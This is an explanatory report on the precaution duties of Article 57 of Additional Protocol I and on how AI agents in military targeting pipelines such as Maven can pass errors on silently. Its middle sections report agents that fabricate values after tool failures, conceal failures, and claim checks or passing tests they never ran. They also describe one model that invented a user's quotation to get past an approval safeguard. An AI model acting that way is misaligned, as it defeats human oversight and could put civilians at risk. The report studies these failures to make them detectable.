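# Precautionary obligations in attack when AI agents handle targeting data

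## What must an attacker check before a strike, and what do AI agents do in targeting?

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. It requires an attacker to take precautions before and during a strike to spare civilians. The most basic precaution is that whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

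The officer who approves a strike has seldom gathered the information for that check first-hand. The officer works from a target file, which records a proposed target's location, function and legal status, the evidence, and the date of the last check. The file comes out of a targeting pipeline, the chain of data sources, software and people that turns intelligence into an approved target. Armed forces increasingly use AI in that chain, and some of the newer software includes AI agents. These are AI models that carry out a task in several steps, calling databases and other software and acting on what they return. If one of those steps goes wrong without raising an alarm, the officer verifies the target against a false record. Whether the law obliges an armed force to look for such errors depends on how treaty wording from 1977 applies to this software, some of which is a few months old.

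### The duties in Article 57

The fullest statement of the precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. (The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs publishes the official text.) It builds on two principles found elsewhere in the Protocol. Under distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under proportionality, they may not strike an otherwise lawful target if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Article 57 requires attackers to check that a strike would comply with both principles. A planner who makes no checks can breach it even if the target turns out to have been lawful.

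Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The test therefore applies to the object as it is at the time of the attack. Under the Protocol, places that normally serve civilians, such as schools, houses and places of worship, are presumed to be in civilian use when there is doubt. A person whose status is in doubt is also legally considered a civilian.

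Article 57 opens with its broadest duty, which is to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. "Operations" is broader than "attacks", so the duty already applies while staff are planning, before anyone has chosen a weapon. The duty has no checklist, but *Principle of precautions*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes a sliding scale in which the law requires more care as the risk to civilians rises.

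The next three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, that it has no special protection, such as Article 56 gives dams and nuclear power stations, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. "Feasible" means roughly what is practically possible in the circumstances.

They must then take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack (the weapon and the way of using it) to avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. This applies even when the expected harm would be proportionate. If a smaller warhead or a strike at night would achieve the same result with fewer deaths, the planner has to consider it.

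Attackers must also not launch an attack that they should expect to cause excessive civilian harm. This prohibition is not limited to what is "feasible", unlike the duties to verify targets and choose weapons carefully.

Once an attack is under way, the attacker must also cancel or suspend it "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty does not say who must do this, so the natural reading is that the duty applies to anyone who can still stop the strike, including a pilot. The "apparent" condition is awkward when software is involved, because an error that nobody notices does not trigger the duty.

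Article 57 also requires an effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. It requires attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A contributor to a Sanremo roundtable (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL, 2021) describes the whole set of precautions as a continuous obligation on people who have the authority and practical ability to take them. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only from a given level of command upwards, but the contributor sees no reason to read that limit into the text.

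*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) identifies three decisions that depend on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions will work. One wrong entry can lead to errors in all three. If a file lists a building's upper floors as offices when families live there, the planner misjudges the building's status, underestimates how many civilians would die and picks too large a bomb.

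### Which states the duties bind

Article 57 binds as treaty law only the states that have joined the treaty, and some of the heaviest users of military AI have not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists about 175 parties, including the United Kingdom (ratified in 1998), Australia (1991), Russia, Ukraine, China and Palestine. The United States signed on 12 December 1977 but never ratified. Iran and Pakistan also signed without ratifying, and Israel is not on the list. Article 57 therefore bound neither side as treaty law in the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

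Customary law fills much of the gap. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as legally binding, and it binds even states that never joined the matching treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist mainly in Protocol I and also in customary law, where they cover both wars between states and internal conflicts. The ICRC's study of customary law restates them as numbered rules. CCDCOE matches the Protocol's articles on precautions to Rules 15 to 20, 22 to 24 and 97 of that study, and *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, traces the central obligations to Rule 15.

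However, the study is the ICRC's reading of what states do and believe, and no government signed it. A government can accept a general duty to take precautions and still dispute how the ICRC words a particular rule. If Article 57 requires British or Australian forces to monitor a targeting pipeline, someone arguing that American or Israeli forces must do the same still has to show that custom requires it.

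### Decision support systems, agents and autonomous weapons

Public debate tends to confuse autonomous weapons with AI decision support systems. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to collect, analyse or rank information for a military decision that a human formally takes. The ICRC does not consider a system that feeds information to a weapon to be an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the decision.

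Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in how a mistake can lead to a death. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, consider a false positive, in which a system classes a civilian or a civilian object as a military target. An autonomous weapon attacks unless something prevents it, whereas with a decision support system a person must first believe the output and act on it. They also caution that which category a system belongs to can depend on its settings. In manual mode, the operator of the American Patriot air defence system decides whether to engage, but in "auto-fire" mode the system makes that decision.

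"AI agent" is a different kind of label, since it describes how the software works and doesn't specify who decides. A conventional image classifier takes in one picture and puts a box around a truck. An agent asked to find out what a building is for might query an imagery archive, choose the next database based on the results, merge what it finds and write a paragraph for an officer to read. Such an agent can be part of a decision support system in which a human makes the final decision, and official descriptions of military agents place them in that role. Blanchard and Bruun write about decision support in general, so applying their points to agents is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

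### One target file, from intelligence to strike

Military doctrines divide targeting differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into a cycle of four phases, which in practice overlap and loop back. A hypothetical example is a file on a workshop at the edge of a town, where an analyst suspects the enemy assembles drones.

In the first phase, commanders set the aims, in this case cutting the enemy's supply of drones. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that meaningful AI support in this phase was still mostly an aspiration.

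Staff assemble most of the file in the second phase, when they identify targets, put them on lists and match them with weapons. A computer-vision model marks trucks in satellite images of the workshop, and an analyst confirms or rejects the marks. Intercepted calls mention deliveries. A mapping database gives the building's registered use. An agent is an obvious choice for gathering these records and checking whether they agree. It can work out that two spellings of a street name mean the same street, summarise the evidence and fill in the fields. Decision support systems reportedly do some of this phase's work already. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine reports about the Israeli military since October 2023 and argue that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Blanchard and Bruun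 explain that some systems nominate people whose daily patterns of behaviour correlate with those of existing suspects.

The duty to verify requires staff to check whether the workshop is contributing effectively to military action now, and how old the evidence is. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US Central Command's preliminary assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, pointed to maps that still didn't show the site's conversion to civilian use, though it is unclear whether AI played any part. Staff then estimate how many civilians the strike would harm and choose the munition. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised an AI chatbot for choosing munitions, and suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. The commander weighs the expected harm against the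 military advantage and approves the target or drops it.

In the third phase, the strike, the force locates the target again. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies until the weapon can no longer be recalled. This final check is fairly simple for a building, but a person must be tracked. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that an Israeli system named "Where's Daddy?" uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place.

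In the fourth phase, analysts assess the damage, and their findings shape the next round of files. According to Klare, the main American system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so a mistaken assessment can quickly become an input to the next attack.

### Maven and its agents in late 2026

That American system is the Maven Smart System, a decision support platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, treat it as a case of drift, in which operators experimented with a video-analysis tool until it became a targeting tool. They think this change calls for a fresh legal review.

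The most detailed public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models flag possible targets in yellow boxes. A user can select one, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons. The user can compare these by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack from the same screen and watch the result.

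Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. CSIS gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and by September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Replacing separate systems with one is convenient, but it may also remove a crude safeguard, since an analyst who walks between separate terminals has some chance of noticing that two of them show conflicting information.

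CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The most popular measure of Maven's value comes from a series of army exercises in which 20 people did work that had taken 2,000 in 2003 (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). These figures measure speed and staffing. CSIS asserts that faster decisions need not reduce analytical rigour, but it gives no error rate to support the claim.

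Named officials have confirmed the broad outline. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the process from finding a target to striking it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said the same month that AI tools were sifting data for the war in Iran and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

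The evidence on language models is thinner. Much of it comes from unnamed sources and from Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed but the public cannot see. The claim that language models speed up targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, comes from one anonymous official in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the US geospatial intelligence agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. Klare goes further and writes, without attribution, that commanders can have target lists generated by category and ranked by strategic importance.

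Anthropic's Claude still powered these functions when CSIS wrote, and press reports describe its use through Maven in the Iran war. By then Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over the company's restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Neither CSIS nor Klare identifies any model that has replaced Claude in Maven.

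The Palantir documents list an agent tool, Maven Agent Studio, which gives users assistants with access to the organisation's own information and software. CSIS also describes two examples that Palantir published in March 2026. In one, detections from another company's AI system flow into Maven, where an agent answers questions about them in ordinary language. In the other, an agent takes in detections from drone sensors and recommends what to do next. An officer who reads that recommendation is two automated steps away from the sensor. These vendor demonstrations do not establish how units use the product in combat.

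The clearest official statement of what AI agents do in targeting is *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 release from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses). Agents in this network are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology, and three regional commands are partners. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, describes the same project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. The two statements are compatible if agents prepare each step and humans approve it. But an agent that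 reduces a large amount of intelligence to a few options still filters what the commander will consider. Blanchard and Bruun attribute this influence to decision support systems that prioritise targets.

The number of agents working on targeting is unknown. DIGITIMES's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China* reports a count for the department's GenAI.mil platform, but that count is not evidence that any of them handles target files. None of these accounts ties an agent to a particular strike. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an anonymous intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

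## How can an AI agent hide an error in targeting data?

The officer who approves a target file reads its finished fields and usually sees little of the queries behind them. If a query fails and the software reports the error, someone can rerun it or leave the field blank. A silent failure is more dangerous because an error in one step raises no alarm, so later steps and people treat the output as sound. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific software that agents use, gives a simple example. A database holds 10,000 records but returns only the first 1,000, and the agent reports on "the records". The report is wrong even if each record is accurate.

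An AI agent can hide an error without intending to mislead, because the reader sees the agent's fluent prose instead of what the database returned. If the agent writes "No protected sites within 300 metres", the reader can't tell from that sentence whether the search found nothing or never ran.

### Faults that any software can have

Several causes of silent failure are much older than AI. Suppose an agent working on the file about the suspected drone workshop searches a database of protected sites for nearby schools and clinics. The database is down for maintenance, but the software that connects to it returns an empty list instead of an error, so the agent concludes that there are none nearby. A wrongly empty result only causes delays in most office work, but in targeting it allows the strike to go ahead.

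An agent can receive old data when a live source doesn't respond, because many programs then use a cache, a saved copy of what they last fetched. This is often sensible, since an old map can be better than no map. But if the reply leaves out the copy's date, the agent cannot tell this morning's map from one made before the clinic opened on the workshop's ground floor. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes stale values and near-duplicate entities among its types of silent error. In a target file, near-duplicates might be two workshops with almost the same name. An old map can also mislead people when no agent is involved, as may have happened at Minab.

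Default values can also hide errors. If a form requires a number for "civilians normally present" and nobody has counted, the software may fill in zero. Later steps cannot distinguish that zero from a real count, so the estimate of civilian harm treats the building as empty even though nobody knows whether it is. Similarly, if an import routine stamps undated records with the day of the import, a ten-year-old entry looks as if someone checked it that day.

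Mismatched formats can also introduce errors. One database gives the workshop's latitude in degrees and decimal minutes, as 34°12.30′ north. Another program reads the last two digits as seconds, which makes it 34°12′30″. The point moves about 370 metres north, where it can fall on another building and still look plausible on a map of the area. Mismatched time zones can similarly place an intercepted call on the wrong night.

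All four faults can occur in a pipeline without AI, but an agent also interprets the data. The audit of scientific software notes that a fairly harmless limitation in a database becomes more serious once an agent treats partial output as complete evidence. An analyst looking at the raw reply might have questioned a blank table or a suspiciously round number.

### What agents do with a bad result

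Some agents catch such faults. To find out how often, researchers deliberately break an agent's tools, which are the outside software it calls, such as a database or a calculator. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of this kind by Sun and colleagues, pointed out that most tool failures come without an error message. In one of its experiments, language models used a faulty calculator and often accepted its wrong answers.

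More recent experiments use agents that work through several steps. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault, one type per run, and compared the final answers with the known correct ones. Across 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer in 45.6% and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated something wrong or unsupported as fact.

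The type of fault affected the rate of false answers more than the choice of model did. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents usually reported that they could not get the data, and only 15.3% of runs ended in a false answer. That share rose to 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete but plausible data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported the "total revenue across all rows" as 32,000 dollars, when the true total was 48,750. The equivalent in targeting would be a count of residents that covers half the street but is reported as complete.

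The 38.3% may be too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing because the reply contained nothing that the researchers' software could degrade.

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs, against 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. With incomplete or malformed data, agents hardly ever repeated the request, presumably because nothing prompted them to. They call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact and builds on it. When they held the point of failure constant and varied only the content of the reply, incomplete data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in about 20%, and an explicit statement that the data was unavailable in 16.0%.

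Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what a model does after a tool replies. They wrote questions about fictional records, such as an account balance or a flight's status, and forced the model to call a tool that never returned a usable value. Their main results cover 688 questions put to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an ordinary operator's prompt, 14.1% of the responses were what they call dishonest. Nearly all of these presented a value that the tool's reply did not support, and a few gave a false reason for declining to answer. When the tool returned an explicit failure message, the rate was zero.

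| What the tool returned | False answers in Sethi and colleagues | False answers in Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout error | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| An empty result | 8.1% | about 20% |
| A cut-off result | 3.5% | 38.3% |
| Unreadable or malformed data | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% | not tested |
| A redacted value | 45.3% | not tested |

The two columns differ most on cut-off results because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, which made the gap visible, while Kaynar and colleagues left a fragment that could be mistaken for the whole result. The timeout figures probably differ because the longer tasks gave agents other ways to reach an answer, some of which misled them.

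For redacted values, Sethi and colleagues count it as a fabrication when a model repeats the unusable text as its answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". An officer would notice this in a target file, so some of the fabrications counted in the 45.3% and the 23.3% would not stay hidden, although another program reading the same field might well accept the text.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice a fault. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and in most trials one tool call went wrong. In some of these trials the tool returned an explicit error. In others it returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list missing one item. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of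 trials where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% may reflect a general tendency to report problems rather than detection of the wrong value.

Wrong values hardly affected whether an agent finished its task in the expected state. Kraishan explains that when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes its report but not its actions. Such errors are more worrying in an agent that compiles target files than in one that books flights, because an agent that compiles target files produces little except reports.

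Using more capable models, or models that reason more, doesn't clearly solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate agent in the test by Kaynar and colleagues, still gave false answers in 27.2% of its runs with incomplete data. When they removed the agents' written reasoning, the overall rate of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so written reasoning seems to help. Kraishan, however, found that "reasoning" models detected faults less often than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points. Kraishan's comparison was between separately trained models, and covered only three pairs, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference when Kraishan tested it on one pair. An instruction never to invent values helped Kaynar's agents with explicit errors but not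 with incomplete data, which makes sense, since an agent can't apply that instruction to a gap it hasn't detected.

### Errors peculiar to language models

A language model can make up a record, whereas a database normally returns only records it holds, though these may be out of date. Suppose the land registry's reply about the workshop is unreadable and the agent writes "registered use: light industrial". The entry is well formed and fits the rest of the file. Language models produce text that is likely in its context, so an invented entry in a file about a suspected drone workshop will presumably tend to support the suspicion.

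Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls this kind of error "input hallucination", a term it uses for inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. It reports that the model did this significantly less than its predecessors in simulated scenarios. However, the scores only compare models, so they can't be used to estimate how often the error would occur with a target file.

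A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. An analyst's note reads "light industrial, possibly residential upstairs, imagery from March 2024". The agent has to fit it into one line and writes "light industrial building". The omitted words would have made a planner look again, because they bear on the building's status, the number of civilians inside and the age of the evidence. Sethi and colleagues looked for answers that passed on a value with a warning that it might be unreliable, and found one in 5,111 responses.

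Long tasks add another round of summarising, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Agents have commonly compressed their earlier work into a summary and continued from there. When OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, it acknowledged that each compression can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding agent can now keep notes and search its earlier work instead. There is no public information on whether military agents have anything similar.

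An agent can also report a check that it never made. For example, it can write "compared with no-strike list: no match" in the file without running the comparison. This may be the worst entry of all, because it gives the next person a reason to skip the check. Anthropic used an automated classifier to search training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In a set of environments shared across models, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

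The same document describes a rarer incident from Anthropic's internal use. A safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model got past it by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic found this and other ways of circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In a targeting pipeline that relies on human sign-off, an invented approval could make it appear that a person had approved a step when no one had.

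These figures are slightly out of date because Anthropic released a successor in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Low rates also need careful reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Errors of this kind are hard to reproduce. A conventional program that misreads a coordinate will usually do so every time, so an engineer can find the fault by rerunning the file. Language models vary from run to run. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task by the same model, with no fault injected, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A pipeline can therefore process a file correctly in testing and misread it in use.

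### Errors that gain confirmation on the way

Armed forces may use several agents in sequence, and an error can become more convincing as it passes between them. Suppose one agent summarises an intercepted call as "deliveries, possibly drone parts". A second agent, which assesses the site's function, writes "receives drone parts". A third compiles the file, finds both statements and records that two sources support the claim, although both statements come from the same call. Human analysts make this mistake too and call it circular reporting. Agents can do it faster, and they can phrase the same claim differently each time, which makes the common origin harder to spot.

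*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025) is the best-known study of failures among cooperating agents. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorted 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 types of failure. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better models "will be insufficient" to remove all of these failures, because many come from how the system divides the work.

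Another paper, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), applies the same classification and reports a prevalence of 9.1% for "incorrect verification", in which an agent approves wrong output, and 6.8% for failure to ask for clarification. Both could easily happen in a targeting pipeline, for example when a reviewing agent sees the ambiguous word "workshop" and approves the file without asking what the place makes.

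*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case close to the example of the intercepted call. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. This second case suggests that adding an agent as a reviewer, an obvious remedy for the first, can backfire. These are individual cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

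An AI agent can introduce an error into targeting data and still appear to work normally. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, notes that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) injected faults modelled on real production incidents and found that corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where they could be traced. About two thirds of those runs still passed the task-completion test. A force that measures its agents by completed target files would count those runs as successes.

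### Error and deception

Several of these studies use words like "fabrication" and "dishonest" mostly to describe a model's output, not an intent to deceive. Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong value stated as fact as fabricated, including an honest sum over incomplete rows. Sethi and colleagues count a model as dishonest in their test if it repeats garbled text as the answer. Neither result shows that the model had the truth available and reported something else.

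Deception in a stricter sense requires a mismatch between the agent's own record and what it reports. An agent that receives an explicit error and then writes "search completed, no match" comes much closer to this than one that trusts an old map. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models for this behaviour on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and mismatched sources of information. The agents typically guessed results, substituted another source for an unavailable one or ran unsupported simulations, and did not report doing so. The paper compares this to an employee who conceals a failure from a superior, but the behaviour alone cannot show whether the agents had anything like an employee's motive.

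*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", through unreliability, from agents that "fail competently", by pursuing goals of their own. Most of the errors in this literature look like incompetence. The distinction matters to anyone trying to find an error, because an agent that merely overlooked a gap may still accurately report which database it queried. If an agent misreports its own work, investigators can't rely on its account and need a record that the agent did not write.

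Investigators cannot tell from a wrong entry in a target file which of these things happened, or whether an agent was involved. The registry may have been wrong for years, or an analyst may have mistyped the coordinates before any agent received them. To blame an agent, investigators would have to show that it received sound data, or a visible warning, and passed on something worse.

### What carries over from civilian tests

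These experiments used bank balances, sales tables, travel bookings and similar data, not target files or military software. The systems that armed forces use may be better or worse. The researchers also injected faults, whereas real databases work most of the time. Many of the models were small or at least a year old. The results therefore don't show that 17.3% of target files contain a fabrication.

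Three separate experiments found that agents handle explicit errors much better than plausible wrong data. This pattern is more likely to carry over to military use than the exact percentages are. Sethi and colleagues found that how well agents coped depended almost entirely on whether the reply signalled the failure, and hardly at all on the subject of the question. There is no obvious reason why a database of buildings should differ from one of bank accounts. Some conditions may be worse in military use. Secrecy rules can withhold part of a record from an agent, and redacted values gave the highest rate of false answers in that test. Intelligence is also often incomplete, so a truncated report looks much like a normal one.

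### Ten steps at 1% each

Small error rates add up over a long pipeline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a target file passes through ten automated steps and that each step fails silently 1% of the time. That rate could arise if 5% of queries hit a fault and the agent passed on one fifth of those faults as fact (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). The civilian tests bear only on the share of faults passed on as fact, while the share of queries that hit a fault depends on the databases of the force in question.

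Each step then works 99% of the time, so the chance that all ten work is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. This means that about 96 of every 1,000 target files contain at least one silent error. Most of these errors may be trivial, such as a misspelt street name, and the figure doesn't measure how many strikes would hit the wrong target. With 20 steps, about 182 of every 1,000 files would contain an error.

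The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another. This assumption can easily be wrong for targeting pipelines, because several steps may draw on the same map, database or language model. If each step fails 1% of the time, between 10 and 100 files in 1,000 are affected, depending on how the failures overlap. The number is 10 if all ten steps always fail together, in which case each affected file contains ten errors, and 100 if no two failures ever fall in the same file.

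Shared faults affect fewer files than independent ones, but they make cross-checking less reliable. If two steps are each wrong in one file in 100 and fail independently, both are wrong in about one file in 10,000, so agreement between them is fairly strong evidence that they are right. If they always fail together because they read the same map, both are wrong in one file in 100, and their entries may well agree. Shared faults also cluster. When the map of one district is out of date, every file from that district can carry the same error, and a spot check of files from other districts will miss it.

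## How can hidden errors in a targeting pipeline be made visible?

Engineers deal with silent failures through instrumentation. They build the pipeline to record and test what each step did, and to report errors to people who can act on them. Most of the components are ordinary software. Their main purpose is to turn a plausible wrong result into an explicit error, which agents handle far better. Each component also leaves a record that a legal adviser can ask to see, such as a date, a code or a log entry.

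### Provenance and age

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when someone collected it and what people or software did to it afterwards. In the hypothetical file on the drone workshop, the entry "light industrial building" would include the original text of the analyst's note, the date of the imagery behind it and the time the agent fetched it. An officer could then open the note and read "possibly residential upstairs".

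These dates need separate fields. If a pipeline keeps only one, it will probably be the date of import, because software can record that automatically. Each kind of entry also needs its own age limit, after which the file cannot advance until someone repeats the check. The limits will differ because a bridge's coordinates may stay accurate for years, while a count of the people in a building may be out of date the same day.

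Provenance also exposes circular reporting. If every claim keeps the identifier of the intercepted call it came from, a simple program can detect that two "sources" for the drone parts are the same call. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), a project involving Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends a web standard for provenance to AI agents. However, provenance cannot show that the original record was correct.

### Searches that fail openly

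A pipeline needs one code for "no record" and another for "query failed". *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents that operate business software, sorts the results of their calls in this way, with separate categories for complete results, results cut off by a length limit, server errors, empty responses and timeouts. In a targeting pipeline, ordinary software would assign the code before the agent sees the reply, and the agent would have no power to change it. For the search for protected sites near the workshop, the rules might be:

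| Result of the search | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| Complete, no record found | Continues, and stores the area searched and the database's date |
| Complete, record found | Shows the record to the planner |
| Cut off, or fields missing | Blocks the file until a complete search succeeds |
| Failed or timed out | Retries, then blocks the file |
| Access denied or details redacted | Sends the file to someone with clearance |
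| Database older than the age limit | Blocks the file until someone checks a newer source |

To block a file means that nobody can approve it until a named person clears the alert and records why.

Codes only work if the database reports its own failures, and some databases don't. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. A query with the job title "vice_president", which the vendor's vocabulary did not include, returned a success code and zero results. When another query gave a range of company sizes in the wrong format, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 records, most of them outside it. The researchers noticed because a second malformed range produced exactly the same count. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect its own failures. A pipeline can catch some of these errors with a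 control query, which is a search whose answer the engineers already know. For example, if a search for a well-known hospital finds nothing, the search has failed.

Steps should also stop when required information is missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged or delayed messages between AI agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs on web, office and programming tasks. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, and zero when the final message carrying the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. In one run, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required fields, though a program that counts fields would have rejected it.

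Simple rules can also catch contradictions that agents overlook. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. One test changed a booking so that the return flight came before the outbound flight. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs, although the outbound date was in the same reply. Comparing two dates takes one line of code. A similar rule could stop a target file if the coordinates from two databases are more than 50 metres apart, which would catch the 370-metre error from misread minutes and seconds.

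The check has to come before anyone uses the data. In another of these tests, the airline's software confirmed a change to a booking but never made it. In 44 runs the agent relied on the false confirmation and also saw evidence against it, but in 27 of those runs it saw the evidence only after relying on the confirmation. An alert that reaches the officer after approval likewise comes too late to inform the approval.

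### Logs of what the agent did

The software that connects an agent to a database can record each call itself, so the agent does not write the log. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes logging every model call, tool call, memory use and branching decision, and linking each action to its cause. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also calls for recording each agent's identity, hand-offs between agents, the decisions of automatic safeguards, and the timing and status of every step. A typical run in that study produced between tens and a few hundred entries, so no officer will read the whole log for each file. *Agent System Operations* (2026) compares many existing products that collect such records, so armed forces would not have to invent the tools.

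A program can then compare the agent's report with the log. If the agent writes "compared with no-strike list: no match", the log should contain a completed query to that list for the right place. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) provides a checklist for such claims: finding the tool call that would support the claim, confirming that it returned relevant data, checking that the data support the claim, and counting the sources the agent opened. In an example from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a coding agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which ran a test, so its claim would fail the first check.

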